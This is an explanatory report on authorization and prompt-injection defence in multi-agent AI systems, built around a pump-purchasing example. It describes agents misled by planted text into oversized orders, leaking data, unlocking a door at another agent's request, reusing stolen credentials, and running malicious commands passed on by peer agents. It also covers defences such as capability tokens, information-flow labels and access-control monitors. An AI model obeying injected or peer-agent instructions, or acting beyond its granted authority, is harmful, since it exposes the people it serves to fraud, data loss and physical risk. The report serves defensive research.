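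To measure recall, the researchers would need a separate list of flaws, perhaps from experts who had studied A2A without seeing the tool's output. Another of their tests suggests the tool may have missed some. They ran the first part of their method on 14 other protocols that already had human-validated state models, and it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If the model of A2A has similar gaps, the tool would have missed any attack that depends on a missing transition.

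The confirmation of the 11 flaws also rests on the judgement of people who helped write the paper. The researchers checked three of the flaws further by writing formal models of them and having software search each model for violations. The software found a violation in every model, even with A2A's existing protections in place, and found none once the researchers added their proposed fix. This confirms their reasoning about those three flaws, provided the models represent the specification correctly.

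### Shared contexts, lost identities and false skills

In A2A, a context groups several tasks into one conversation, and the remote agent may remember preferences, approvals and business data from it. A client can start a new task in an existing context by supplying the context's ID. A2A's firm rules on authorization cover tasks, but Lotfi and colleagues found no equivalent rule for contexts.

Suppose the purchasing company has discussed its budget and deadline with the supplier's agent in one context. A rival, also a genuine customer of the supplier, learns the context's ID and starts a task there. The supplier's agent may then use the company's conversation to answer the rival. The rival's messages also join the history and can influence the company's next quote.

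The attack depends on learning the ID, and a careful operator can already block it by having the supplier's agent record who created each context and turn away anyone the creator has not admitted. The agent needs to know only its immediate caller to do this, so the flaw is an argument for stricter duties on called agents, and proof of the whole chain would add little.

To see the identity flaw, suppose the carrier's agent needs access to the purchasing company's loading-bay calendar before it can confirm a delivery time. It pauses its task and asks for authorization. The supplier's agent relays the request to the purchasing agent, which relays it to a manager.

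The manager sees a request from the company's own agent. A2A gives neither the manager nor the service that issues the credential verifiable information about which agent needs the access, how many agents are in between, or whether the carrier asked for anything. A dishonest supplier's agent could have invented the request. If the credential then travels down the chain, the supplier's agent can keep a copy and reuse it later.

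The secure channel that A2A recommends for such credentials does not prevent this, because the protocol never identifies the agent meant to receive them. The sender therefore cannot restrict a credential to that agent. This is the clearest case for carrying identity in the protocol, because neither the manager's caution nor the carrier's honesty can make up for the missing identification.

The skills flaw concerns proof about the called agent. A rogue agent could publish a properly signed card that offers freight services. The supplier's agent could then choose it, send it the customer's address, and copy its false confirmation into the quote, all without causing a protocol error.

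Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity flaws to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. They consider these two flaws the most severe, and say A2A's technical steering committee is working with them to address both in the specification. They do not say how the committee assessed the flaws.

### Attaching a history to the freight booking

OAuth, the authorization standard that MCP uses, can already record that one party acts for another. In token exchange, an agent sends an authorization server its own credential and the token it received, and the server returns a new token. Otsuka and colleagues explain that this new token can name the original user and the acting agent separately, so the agent no longer has to pass itself off as the user.

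The supplier and the carrier probably use different authorization servers. For that case, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that combines existing standards, recommends two steps. The supplier's agent first exchanges its current token for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to the carrier's authorization server, which issues a token for the carrier's agent. The carrier's server must trust whoever signed the grant.

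It isn't obvious whom the token should name, because the purchasing company's request started the work but the supplier is paying for the truck. If the token names the company as the party being served, the carrier may look for an account that doesn't exist. If it names the supplier, the record omits the company. A useful record would have to distinguish the party that asked from the party whose authority is used to pay, much as Hardy's compiler needed to distinguish who asked from whose authority it was using.

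Token exchange also has a technical weakness in long chains. A token can list earlier actors, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these entries are informational only. The standard does not define how to preserve or check the path from one exchange to the next, so the carrier would have to trust whichever server issued the latest token.

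Signed delegation records would reduce that dependence. The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), a proposal but not yet a standard, adds a signed receipt at each hop and links the receipts. Each receipt records which issuer added which agent. In the pump example, the purchasing company's server would sign the first receipt and the supplier's server the second. The carrier could check both signatures, and the supplier could not invent a customer without that customer's signing key.

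The supplier could still hide a customer by booking the truck in its own name and beginning a new chain, in which all the signatures would be valid. To prevent this, a carrier would have to refuse bookings without a customer's receipt, including those the supplier makes for its own stock.

Prasad and colleagues define six ways to carry the chain, and the IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026) proposes another field for the delegation history. Even if the industry settles on one format, recipients may not be able to make full use of it. Otsuka and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions across hops. The carrier's software might read that the company authorised a "quotation" but be unable to determine whether that includes reserving a truck.

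### Tokens that only their holder can use

A delegation record would not stop the supplier's agent from reusing the calendar credential. To prevent such reuse, Lotfi and colleagues propose tokens that work at only one service and for only one holder. The issuer ties the token to the holder's public key, and the holder signs fresh data with the matching private key on each request. A copied token is useless without the private key, which never leaves the holder's system.

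If the calendar service issued such a token for the carrier's agent, the supplier's agent could relay it but not use it. But the service must first identify the carrier's agent as the final recipient, so holder-bound tokens depend on the delegation record. If a dishonest supplier's agent can present itself as the final recipient, the service will tie the token to that agent's key, and the agent will be able to use it.

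Participants at the IETF meeting responded similarly to Rampalli's orchestrator. One asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. Another suggested that OAuth already had ways to prevent this. Both comments suggest that some identity loss occurs because agents run on shared credentials, a practice a company can stop without waiting for a new protocol.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for the services inside one organisation. The supplier's agent might rely on separate programs for prices, stock and payments. If it passes the customer's access token to each of them, a thief who finds the token in a log can use it to start a new transaction. A transaction token covers a single job with fixed details, such as the amount, and expires quickly. It is designed for use within one trust domain, so it would protect the supplier's internal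 steps but not, by itself, the booking with the carrier.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) doubt that tokens suit these chains. A token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, but agents choose their next steps as they go, so each new delegation requires another nested token. Ibrahim and Li would instead keep delegations in a live graph of who may act for whom, and check it whenever an agent acts. If the purchasing company withdrew its request, the next check would fail, whereas an unexpired token might still work.

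The graph is attractive within one company. If the purchasing company, the supplier and the carrier shared one, somebody would have to run it and all three would have to trust it. Kasselman and colleagues keep tokens but make them expire quickly, and they require any party notified of a revocation to stop using the affected tokens. Tokens can still be misused for a short time, but no company has to open its authorization records to the others.

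### Who vouches for a skill?

To address false skill claims, Lotfi and colleagues propose third-party attestation. A freight association, for example, might test the carrier's agent and sign a statement, valid for one year, that ties the booking skill to that agent's identity and key. Before sending a sensitive task, the supplier's agent would have to verify the statement with a key from its own list of trusted attesters. It must not fetch the key from an address on the card, because a rogue carrier could supply both a false statement and a matching key.

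*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a suite of protocols. Every skill an agent advertises would be a signed credential that works only for that agent. A separate identity card would bind the agent to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

The two proposals differ in who signs the credential. In Zou and colleagues' proposal, whoever distributes a skill also issues its credential, and outside endorsement is optional. This credential can prove that the agent has the genuine version of the software, but a distributor has an interest in approving its own product. An independent attester is more useful to a stranger, but someone has to pay for the testing, and an attester paid by the agents it examines also has a conflict of interest.

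An attestation can also become outdated, because the carrier's operator may replace the model behind its agent a week after the test. One framework that Otsuka and colleagues describe puts a fingerprint of the model and software version into the agent's identity, so any change to either invalidates that identity. The carrier would then need a new attestation after every update. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that an attestation does not cover what the agent does when it runs.

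### The IETF draft on agent authentication

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the identity firm Okta, combine several of these remedies in their draft. It treats an agent as a workload, gives it a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, and explains which existing standards to use for each step, without inventing a new protocol. It rejects fixed API keys as a form of agent identity because anyone can copy them and they do not identify the holder.

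The July 2026 version relies mainly on logs to record the history of a chain. Companies MUST keep tamper-evident records of the agent, the user or system it acted for, the requested action and the decision. Operators SHOULD be able to reconstruct the full chain afterwards. These records would help the supplier find out why it paid for a truck, but a log kept at another company does not help the carrier decide whether to accept the booking.

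The draft is stricter about consent. An agent MUST NOT treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorization, and the approval has to lead to a grant from an authorization server. But the draft acknowledges that existing standards don't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, as in the manager's case with the loading-bay calendar.

Reactions at the IETF were mostly favourable. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work in June but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards", with an unclear division between OAuth and the newer tools for workload identity. Another participant asked the editors to ensure it covered chains of several agents. In July one person opposed adopting the draft at that stage, saying it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

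By 9 September 2026, the working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor under the group's own name, according to the draft's record. Adoption does not make the text a standard, and the group can still change any of it. In August, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapted the framework for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, had told the June meeting that companies using MCP constantly ask how to authenticate agents.

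### A valid signature on a bad order

Suppose all these proposals were in force when planted text led the purchasing agent to order two thousand pumps instead of two hundred. The company's server would sign the first record, and the purchasing agent would prove that it held its key. The supplier would receive a complete, valid history that led back to a real customer. The supplier might then be less likely to phone the purchasing manager than if it had received no history.

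Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the container, such as a token or a signed card, and not the model, its instructions or its next action. An agent can pass every check and exceed its mandate a moment later because of an injected instruction, an invented tool call or a change in the model. A signature also cannot show whether the sender is honest or competent, since a supplier that intends to deliver faulty pumps can still validly sign its quote.

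One reply is to keep credentials away from the language model, the part of the agent that can be misled. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to them. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, a message to the working group's mailing list, would put credentials and signing behind a separate component that applies its own policy. The model would send narrowly defined requests, which the component could reject. If the company's policy capped pump orders at three hundred, the component would not sign the order for two thousand. But this protection depends on the cap, and the supplier would have to trust that the company had set one.

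There is also the commercial objection that the carrier may have no reason to care who the supplier's customer is, since it has a contract with the supplier and gives it credit. Hauliers have long worked this way. If the booking turns out to be a mistake, the supplier pays, and it was the one that could have required a confirmed order first.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary purchases in which each company takes responsibility for its own orders. It fails for the calendar credential, because the manager is granting access to the company's own systems and has no contract with the carrier. The case for proof of who asked is strongest when a distant agent requests something that belongs to the original principal. In a chain of ordinary sales, such proof is mainly useful for finding out afterwards what went wrong.

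### What a full chain reveals

A full history would expose some of what A2A lets companies keep hidden. The carrier needs the delivery address anyway, but if the supplier asks five carriers for a price, a full history would identify the customer to all five. It might also name the manager who started the task. If the carrier then subcontracted the job, the subcontractor would learn of the whole relationship. Proof in the other direction would show the customer which carrier the supplier uses, and the customer could book that carrier directly next time.

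The proposals try to limit this disclosure. The June version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues includes options to disclose the full chain, a subset of it or only the current actor. Kasselman and colleagues require that exchanges between organisations disclose only what the authorization decision needs. Where possible, they prefer opaque tokens, which reveal nothing when read, so the recipient has to check them with the issuer. The issuer can then limit the details it returns, but it also learns about every check, and that information may itself be sensitive.

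Otsuka and colleagues describe a more private method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The supplier might prove that the delivery request came from an approved customer without revealing which one. The carrier could then accept the booking but could not recognise a customer whose earlier bookings had all been false. An investigator would also need some way to recover the customer's name.

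## The view that authority should be limited to the task

A signed history could show the supplier who ordered two thousand pumps, but it would not limit the size of the order. Some security researchers would rather restrict the actions that any message can trigger. If the purchasing agent's permission for this job covers at most two hundred pumps and expires on Friday, planted text in a rival's quote may still mislead the agent, but an order for two thousand will fail.

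This view is attractive because neither side has to judge the other's honesty. If the supplier's agent can read only the requesting customer's prices when it answers a request for a quote, a hostile customer can get no more from it than an honest one. The purchasing company doesn't need to know whether a quote contains hidden instructions if nothing in the quote can affect its other orders. Ordinary software can reliably check an action against a list of permitted actions, while language models are unreliable at judging honesty.

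### Tokens that can only shrink

A capability token gives agents a version of the capabilities that Hardy wanted for the compiler. Consider the carrier's request to see the loading-bay calendar:

1. The purchasing company issues its agent a token to read the calendar and book slots in it.
2. The purchasing agent adds the restrictions "read only" and "Thursday", and gives the narrower token to the supplier's agent.
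3. The supplier's agent adds "morning" and passes the token to the carrier's agent.
4. The carrier's agent presents the token and sees the free slots for Thursday morning.

The supplier's agent can keep a copy, but the copy reveals only Thursday's slots. Nobody had to ask the issuer to narrow the token. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifiable delegation across MCP and A2A, points out that only the authorization server can narrow an ordinary OAuth token. Google DeepMind has proposed its own tokens for delegation between agents, based on an older design called macaroons.

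Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, also use macaroons and explain why a holder cannot widen one. The issuer starts with a secret, and each restriction produces a new code:

sig₀ = HMAC(secret, request number)
sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "read only")
sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "Thursday")

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The supplier's agent receives the text of every restriction but only the latest code, sig₂. It can use sig₂ to add "morning", but to remove "Thursday" it would need sig₁, which it cannot work out from sig₂. When somebody uses the token, the issuer recomputes the whole chain from its secret and rejects the token if the final code doesn't match the one on the token.

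*AgentCap* (2026) treats a request to widen a token's authority as malformed, and checks every link back to the original grant each time an agent uses the token. This approach is still new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes narrowing authority at each hop as an intuition found in a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

A token can also grant authority only over what its issuer controls. The purchasing company cannot grant the right to charge the supplier's freight account, so preventing the unwanted truck still depends on the supplier's policy.

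### Testing the limits on delegation

*DelegateGuard* describes a monitor of the same name that sits outside the language model and checks every action that moves data. Each grant specifies who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate it. An agent can pass on a grant only if

data(child) ⊆ data(parent),
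operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent),
destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent),
depth(child) < depth(parent),

and the child's purpose falls within the parent's. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that descends from it. If the company calls off the pump purchase, an agent that wakes up an hour later with a queued task can no longer act on it.

The researchers built five office workflows, such as summarising a confidential contract, and planted instructions in tool outputs, shared memory and messages between agents. Two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 attacked cases, and the monitor stopped all of these proposals. That result mainly confirms that the software follows its rules, because each attack involved something outside the grant.

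A comparison on complete workflows, run with scripted agents, is more informative:

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Data labels alone | 20% | 100% |
| Filter on outgoing content | 0% | 20% |
| *DelegateGuard* | 20% | 100% |

On this measure the monitor did no better than a fixed list. It did better in ten other tests, in which an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The monitor blocked all ten actions, while the list allowed them. With a live model that could revise its plan after a refusal, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all 45 ordinary tasks succeeded.

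### Labels that follow the data

A capability token limits what an agent may do, whatever prompted the action. Information-flow rules also depend on what influenced the action. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply two such rules to agents that operate a web browser. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent reads something, its context takes on the stricter of the old and new labels.

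The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows data to reach a recipient r only if

r ∈ R(context) ∩ R(message),

where R is the set of parties allowed to read everything in the context or the message.

The trusted-action rule covers inbound risk. Text in a supplier's quote may enter the purchasing agent's decision loop, but it cannot influence an order. The permitted-flow rule covers the outbound risk of disclosing data. If only the company may read its pump budget, the agent cannot reveal the figure when the supplier asks. The trusted-action rule also covers outbound actions, such as an unwanted payment, because the harm begins with the text that prompted them.

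Zverev and colleagues relax this for actions that only send data, which need to satisfy just one of the rules. A user can therefore have an agent enter a home address on a new shop's website, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

If the purchasing agent could never use untrusted text, it could never buy anything from a new supplier. Zverev and colleagues address this problem by hiding such text behind placeholders. The agent might see only that a quote has arrived, and have a separate model with no tools extract the price, which also stays hidden. The agent can reveal the text, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve any consequential action that follows.

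The researchers tested this with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks on 28 linked websites. They assumed an attacker could dictate a model's output once it read untrusted text. No attack succeeded with any of five recent models, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

These results depend on people as well as software. The agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The experiment assumed a user who could always recognise an unsafe request, but users in the WhatsApp demonstration could not see what they were approving. The system also relies on the user to list trustworthy websites, and on the operators of those sites to label private data and content from outsiders. A purchasing company has no reason to believe the labels that an unfamiliar supplier puts on its own quote, so it would have to treat the whole quote as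 untrusted.

### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a forerunner of many of these systems, in 2025. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) called it an apparently important advance because it treats the language model as untrusted and relies on the surrounding software for security.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

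For the pumps, the program might fetch three quotes, extract the prices and order from the cheapest supplier. An instruction hidden in a quote to cancel a rival's existing order would have no effect, because the program has no step that cancels orders. A quote could still influence which supplier wins, because the program chooses on price.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found gaps in the tracking. For example, a program might mark a supplier as approved by default and change this only if its quote fails a check. If the quote passes, the program changes nothing, so "approved" can keep its trusted label even though untrusted text determined the outcome.

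CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that protecting each agent separately is not enough. They connected a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and protected each one with CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

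The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that the caller treated as untrusted became a trusted instruction when it reached the called agent. Their remedy splits each call into two channels. One carries instructions and may not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data that the called agent's program can use but its planning model cannot see.

Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the two channels. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against the newer GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

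The two channels suit a company that runs all the agents itself. When a customer's agent calls a supplier's agent, the customer's software would have to keep untrusted text out of the instruction channel. The supplier's agent cannot check that it did, so it would again be relying on the customer's good behaviour.

### When an agent is already compromised

Limits on authority matter most when an agent is already working against its user. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated this with a third-party web search agent and a smart lock agent. Hidden instructions made the search agent ask the other agents to unlock the front door whenever the user ran a search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent did and unlocked the door as asked.

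Their defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, which means it enforces rules that the agents cannot override. It keeps a graph of which agents and tools have passed information to each other. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, however many agents are in between. When Ji and colleagues repeated the demonstration, this rule blocked the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock, and the door stayed shut.

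That was a single case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for attacks of this kind. On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection against single agents, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. On a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, the share of correct tool calls rose with SEAgent from 70.33% to 74.73% in tasks that needed one tool, but fell from 79.27% to 71.34% in tasks that needed two.

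The tests of ordinary work by several agents ran without the security policies, so they do not measure how much useful cooperation the smart-lock rule would prevent, which could be a great deal. To a new customer, the supplier's agent is unverified, and placing an order is a sensitive action. Applied literally, the rule would stop the purchasing agent from ordering anything based on the supplier's quote. SEAgent also depends on trustworthy tools and correct labels. In these experiments, a language model produced the labels and a human then checked them.

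Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigned the work, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the proposed action, and an executor carried it out on a database of emails. The study used 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe.

In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a compromised version that forged approvals and held the key for signing them. Without protection, every unsafe task went ahead. They then had the executor check both the signature and a separate policy on what each action could touch. This blocked every unsafe task and allowed all 36 safe ones, even though the validator was still compromised.

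Safin and colleagues also tested the two checks separately. The signature check alone stopped no attacks, because the attacker had stolen the signing key, while the policy check alone was as effective as both together. This suggests that limiting authority is more effective than proving who approved something, at least when an attacker has the key. They did not test an attacker without the key, against whom signatures should be more useful.

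Their other attack put a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions even without protection, but it led the validator to reject many safe tasks. With both checks on, 49.1% of safe tasks failed. Adding a model that removed the forged claims before they reached the validator reduced this to 7.4%. The policy had prevented harmful actions, but it could not stop an attacker from blocking safe tasks.

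The zero rate of unsafe actions shows that software can enforce a correct policy when a model fails, but it doesn't show that a company could write one for tasks it has not seen. In the main tests, the policy copied the label that marked each task as safe or unsafe. The researchers then wrote an independent policy that gave the same protection and agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, but they had written the tasks too.

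### Who writes the policy?

A small mistake in a policy can undo the protection. *DelegateGuard* reports a test in which researchers left the monitor unchanged but added one external destination to the original grant, as an administrator might for convenience. Attacks then succeeded in 30 of 45 cases instead of none. Other mistakes made the policy too strict. For example, leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 ordinary tasks.

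Writing policies by hand also becomes harder as the number of tools grows. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) warn that organisations with hundreds of interfaces could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

Veski and colleagues try to derive the permissions automatically. When a user makes a request, a small model compares it with descriptions of every available permission and grants the closest matches, up to a fixed maximum. They tested this on a collection of 1,217 tools:

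| Maximum permissions granted | Requests that received everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

No request in this collection needed more than three permissions, yet a limit of three left almost a third of requests without a permission they needed. A limit of ten is a reasonable compromise, since ten is still far fewer than 1,217 and agents can narrow the permissions further before delegating. But one unnecessary permission may be enough for an attacker if it is the right to send email. The method also again relies on a model to judge what a request means, although the model does so before any agent has read outside text.

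### Open-ended tasks

Authority is hard to limit to the task when what the agent needs to do depends on what it discovers. "Order two hundred pumps for less than this price" is easy to turn into a set of permissions, but an agent told to "find out why the pumps keep failing and sort it out" might have to read maintenance records, write to the manufacturer or order a different model. If the owner grants all of these permissions in advance, the limits restrict little. If not, the agent will keep stopping to ask.

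CaMeL has this problem because it plans before it reads. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan too early. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels for instructions and data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss therefore seems to be smaller with better models, probably because they anticipate more of what might happen.

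Estimates of CaMeL's usefulness on the AgentDojo benchmark vary widely. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the paper's own system. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL and came from a paper promoting a rival, so it probably doesn't show CaMeL at its best. SecureClaw lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, which may partly explain why it completed more tasks.

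Information-flow rules have a related problem called label creep. After an agent reads something sensitive, everything it produces is labeled sensitive, and so is the work of any agent that uses that output. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without language models, how labels spread through teams of agents. They measured the share of tool calls that involved sensitive data, since a strict policy might block those calls.

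Direct links between agents helped, because messages did not leave labels on intermediaries. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also helped. As tasks became longer, layouts that relied on intermediaries fell further behind the ideal one. But even the ideal layout did not stop labels from spreading, and linking every agent directly greatly increases the number of connections to monitor.

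Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. For example, the purchasing company could treat a quoted price as safe to use in an order once a program confirms that it is a number below a set limit. *The LLMbda Calculus* similarly finds that some kinds of task require weaker defences, and argues for making each exception explicit. Somebody still has to decide which exceptions are safe, and a bad one would let an attacker through, as an overly broad grant would.

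### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

Ji and colleagues gave CaMeL a task in which a homeowner asked an agent to let his daughter into the house, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's own, so the agent let in a stranger. A policy could have rejected any ID that came from a message, but the owner had specifically asked the agent to use one.

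The purchasing agent would face the same difficulty if it had to take a supplier's bank details from an invoice. The company could restrict payments to accounts it has already verified by other means, which is sensible but slows a first purchase from a new supplier.

*DelegateGuard* proves a more general limit on monitors that check who is acting, for what purpose, on which labelled data and to which destination, but not the content itself. Such a monitor makes the same decision about a harmless message and one that contains a secret if the two are otherwise identical, so it cannot prevent a leak when the permitted destination is public. All the remaining leaks in the live-model test came from the code-review workflow, where agents were allowed to post comments that outsiders could read.

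The researchers recommend checking the content as well, but their own comparison shows that this is difficult. The filter that stopped every leak also blocked most of the ordinary tasks, because it looked for secret content in outgoing messages and could not distinguish a leak from a disclosure the user wanted.

An order for two hundred unwanted pumps would also pass every check, but a narrow grant of authority limits the company's loss to the price of the pumps. Whether the agent places the order depends on how its model responds to the supplier's message.

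## How readily models follow other agents

A purchasing agent may have permission to buy two hundred pumps, but its model still has to decide whether to buy them. If models could reliably tell instructions from information, a calling agent would need far fewer of the safeguards that engineers now build around it, such as labels that follow the data and separate channels for instructions. A called agent would still need its checks, because a customer who asks for a rival's discount is giving a real instruction, and the agent has to decide whether to obey it.

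### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Each company trains its models to follow its own document.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks sources of instructions by authority. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then the application's developer, then the user. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so a model should treat any instruction it finds there as information.

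Users can give such text authority, sometimes without saying so. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature presumably wants it to follow the instruction files in the project. This allowance dates from October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Under it, the model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. It should ask before following an instruction that the user might have intended but that could have serious side effects. A file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

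A supplier's quote is somewhere in between, because the purchasing company asked for it but had no say in its wording. The agent can probably follow a line asking the buyer to confirm the delivery address, but not one asking it to cancel another order. A vague brief from the company makes this harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI recommends users give agents specific instructions instead of broad access and vague directions.

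OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports changes to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on how models should use memories, past conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to an older one, so the 2025 ranking is probably still a fair guide. The October 2025 and October 2026 versions both include the warning that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

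Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly sets out factors for Claude, the company's model, to weigh when deciding what to do. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules for itself. Claude should follow instructions only from its principals, who are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. It should believe information only as far as it trusts the source.

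Judgement helps in cases like the freight booking, where no ranking of sources can determine whether a request for a quote justifies hiring a truck. But judgement is harder to test than a rule, and both approaches depend on the model correctly identifying who is speaking.

### The same words in a request and a reply

OpenAI's 2025 ranking of message sources has no separate place for other agents. The application labels each message as coming from OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. The authority of another agent's message therefore depends on which label the developer's software gives it.

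When the purchasing agent calls the supplier's agent, the quote would normally come back as a tool output, which has no authority by default. The supplier's developer has to choose how to present the incoming request to the model. The user role is a natural choice because OpenAI describes it as being for end users' input or as a catch-all for other data, but a request placed there has a user's authority. The words "send me your full price list" would then be an instruction in the request, but only information if they appeared in the quote.

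Anthropic's rule has a similar effect. Claude should treat a reply from an agent it has called as information rather than instructions, because that agent is not one of its principals. But when a calling agent's request arrives where a user's message normally would, the caller looks to Claude like a principal.

This difference makes sense, since a called agent that ignored every request would be useless. But in theory it leaves the called agent less protected than the caller. The supplier's developer can partly make up for this, because the developer's instructions outrank the user's. For example, an instruction never to reveal one customer's terms to another should hold no matter what the customer's agent asks. The developer could also mark the whole request as untrusted text and tell the model which kinds of request it may act on.

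OpenAI's rules also cover work that a model delegates. The user and the model agree on limits, such as a maximum cost and a time to stop, and the model must ensure that every sub-agent and third party keeps to them and obeys any order to stop. A company that runs all the agents itself can arrange this. The purchasing agent can write the limits into its request, but it can't ensure that the supplier's agent follows them, because A2A hides the supplier's work.

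### Requests that come from a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program on the computer that hosted them. In one condition, the user's message contained the command to run it. In another, the command was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. In a third, an agent that could not run commands received the document and passed the command to a peer agent that could.

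The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt and tried each up to three times per model. They counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. Combining their results for each prompt gives a second measure, the share of model-prompt pairs in which the program ran.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once | Share of model and prompt pairings |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
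| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

Llama 4 refused every version from a user or a document but ran four of the six for a peer. Claude 4 Opus ran two versions for a user, one from a document and five for a peer. Across all the models, though, the gap between a peer and a user is modest, and five models ran fewer versions for a peer than for a user. Much of the gap comes from models that were cautious with users but not with other agents.

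Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy. They may be right, but the comparison changed more than the sender. The called agent's instructions stated that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations, so obeying a peer was its job. Peers also sent the command by itself, while commands from users and documents came with urgent, manipulative text that pressed the model to act at once. A cautious model may have reacted to that text more than to the command.

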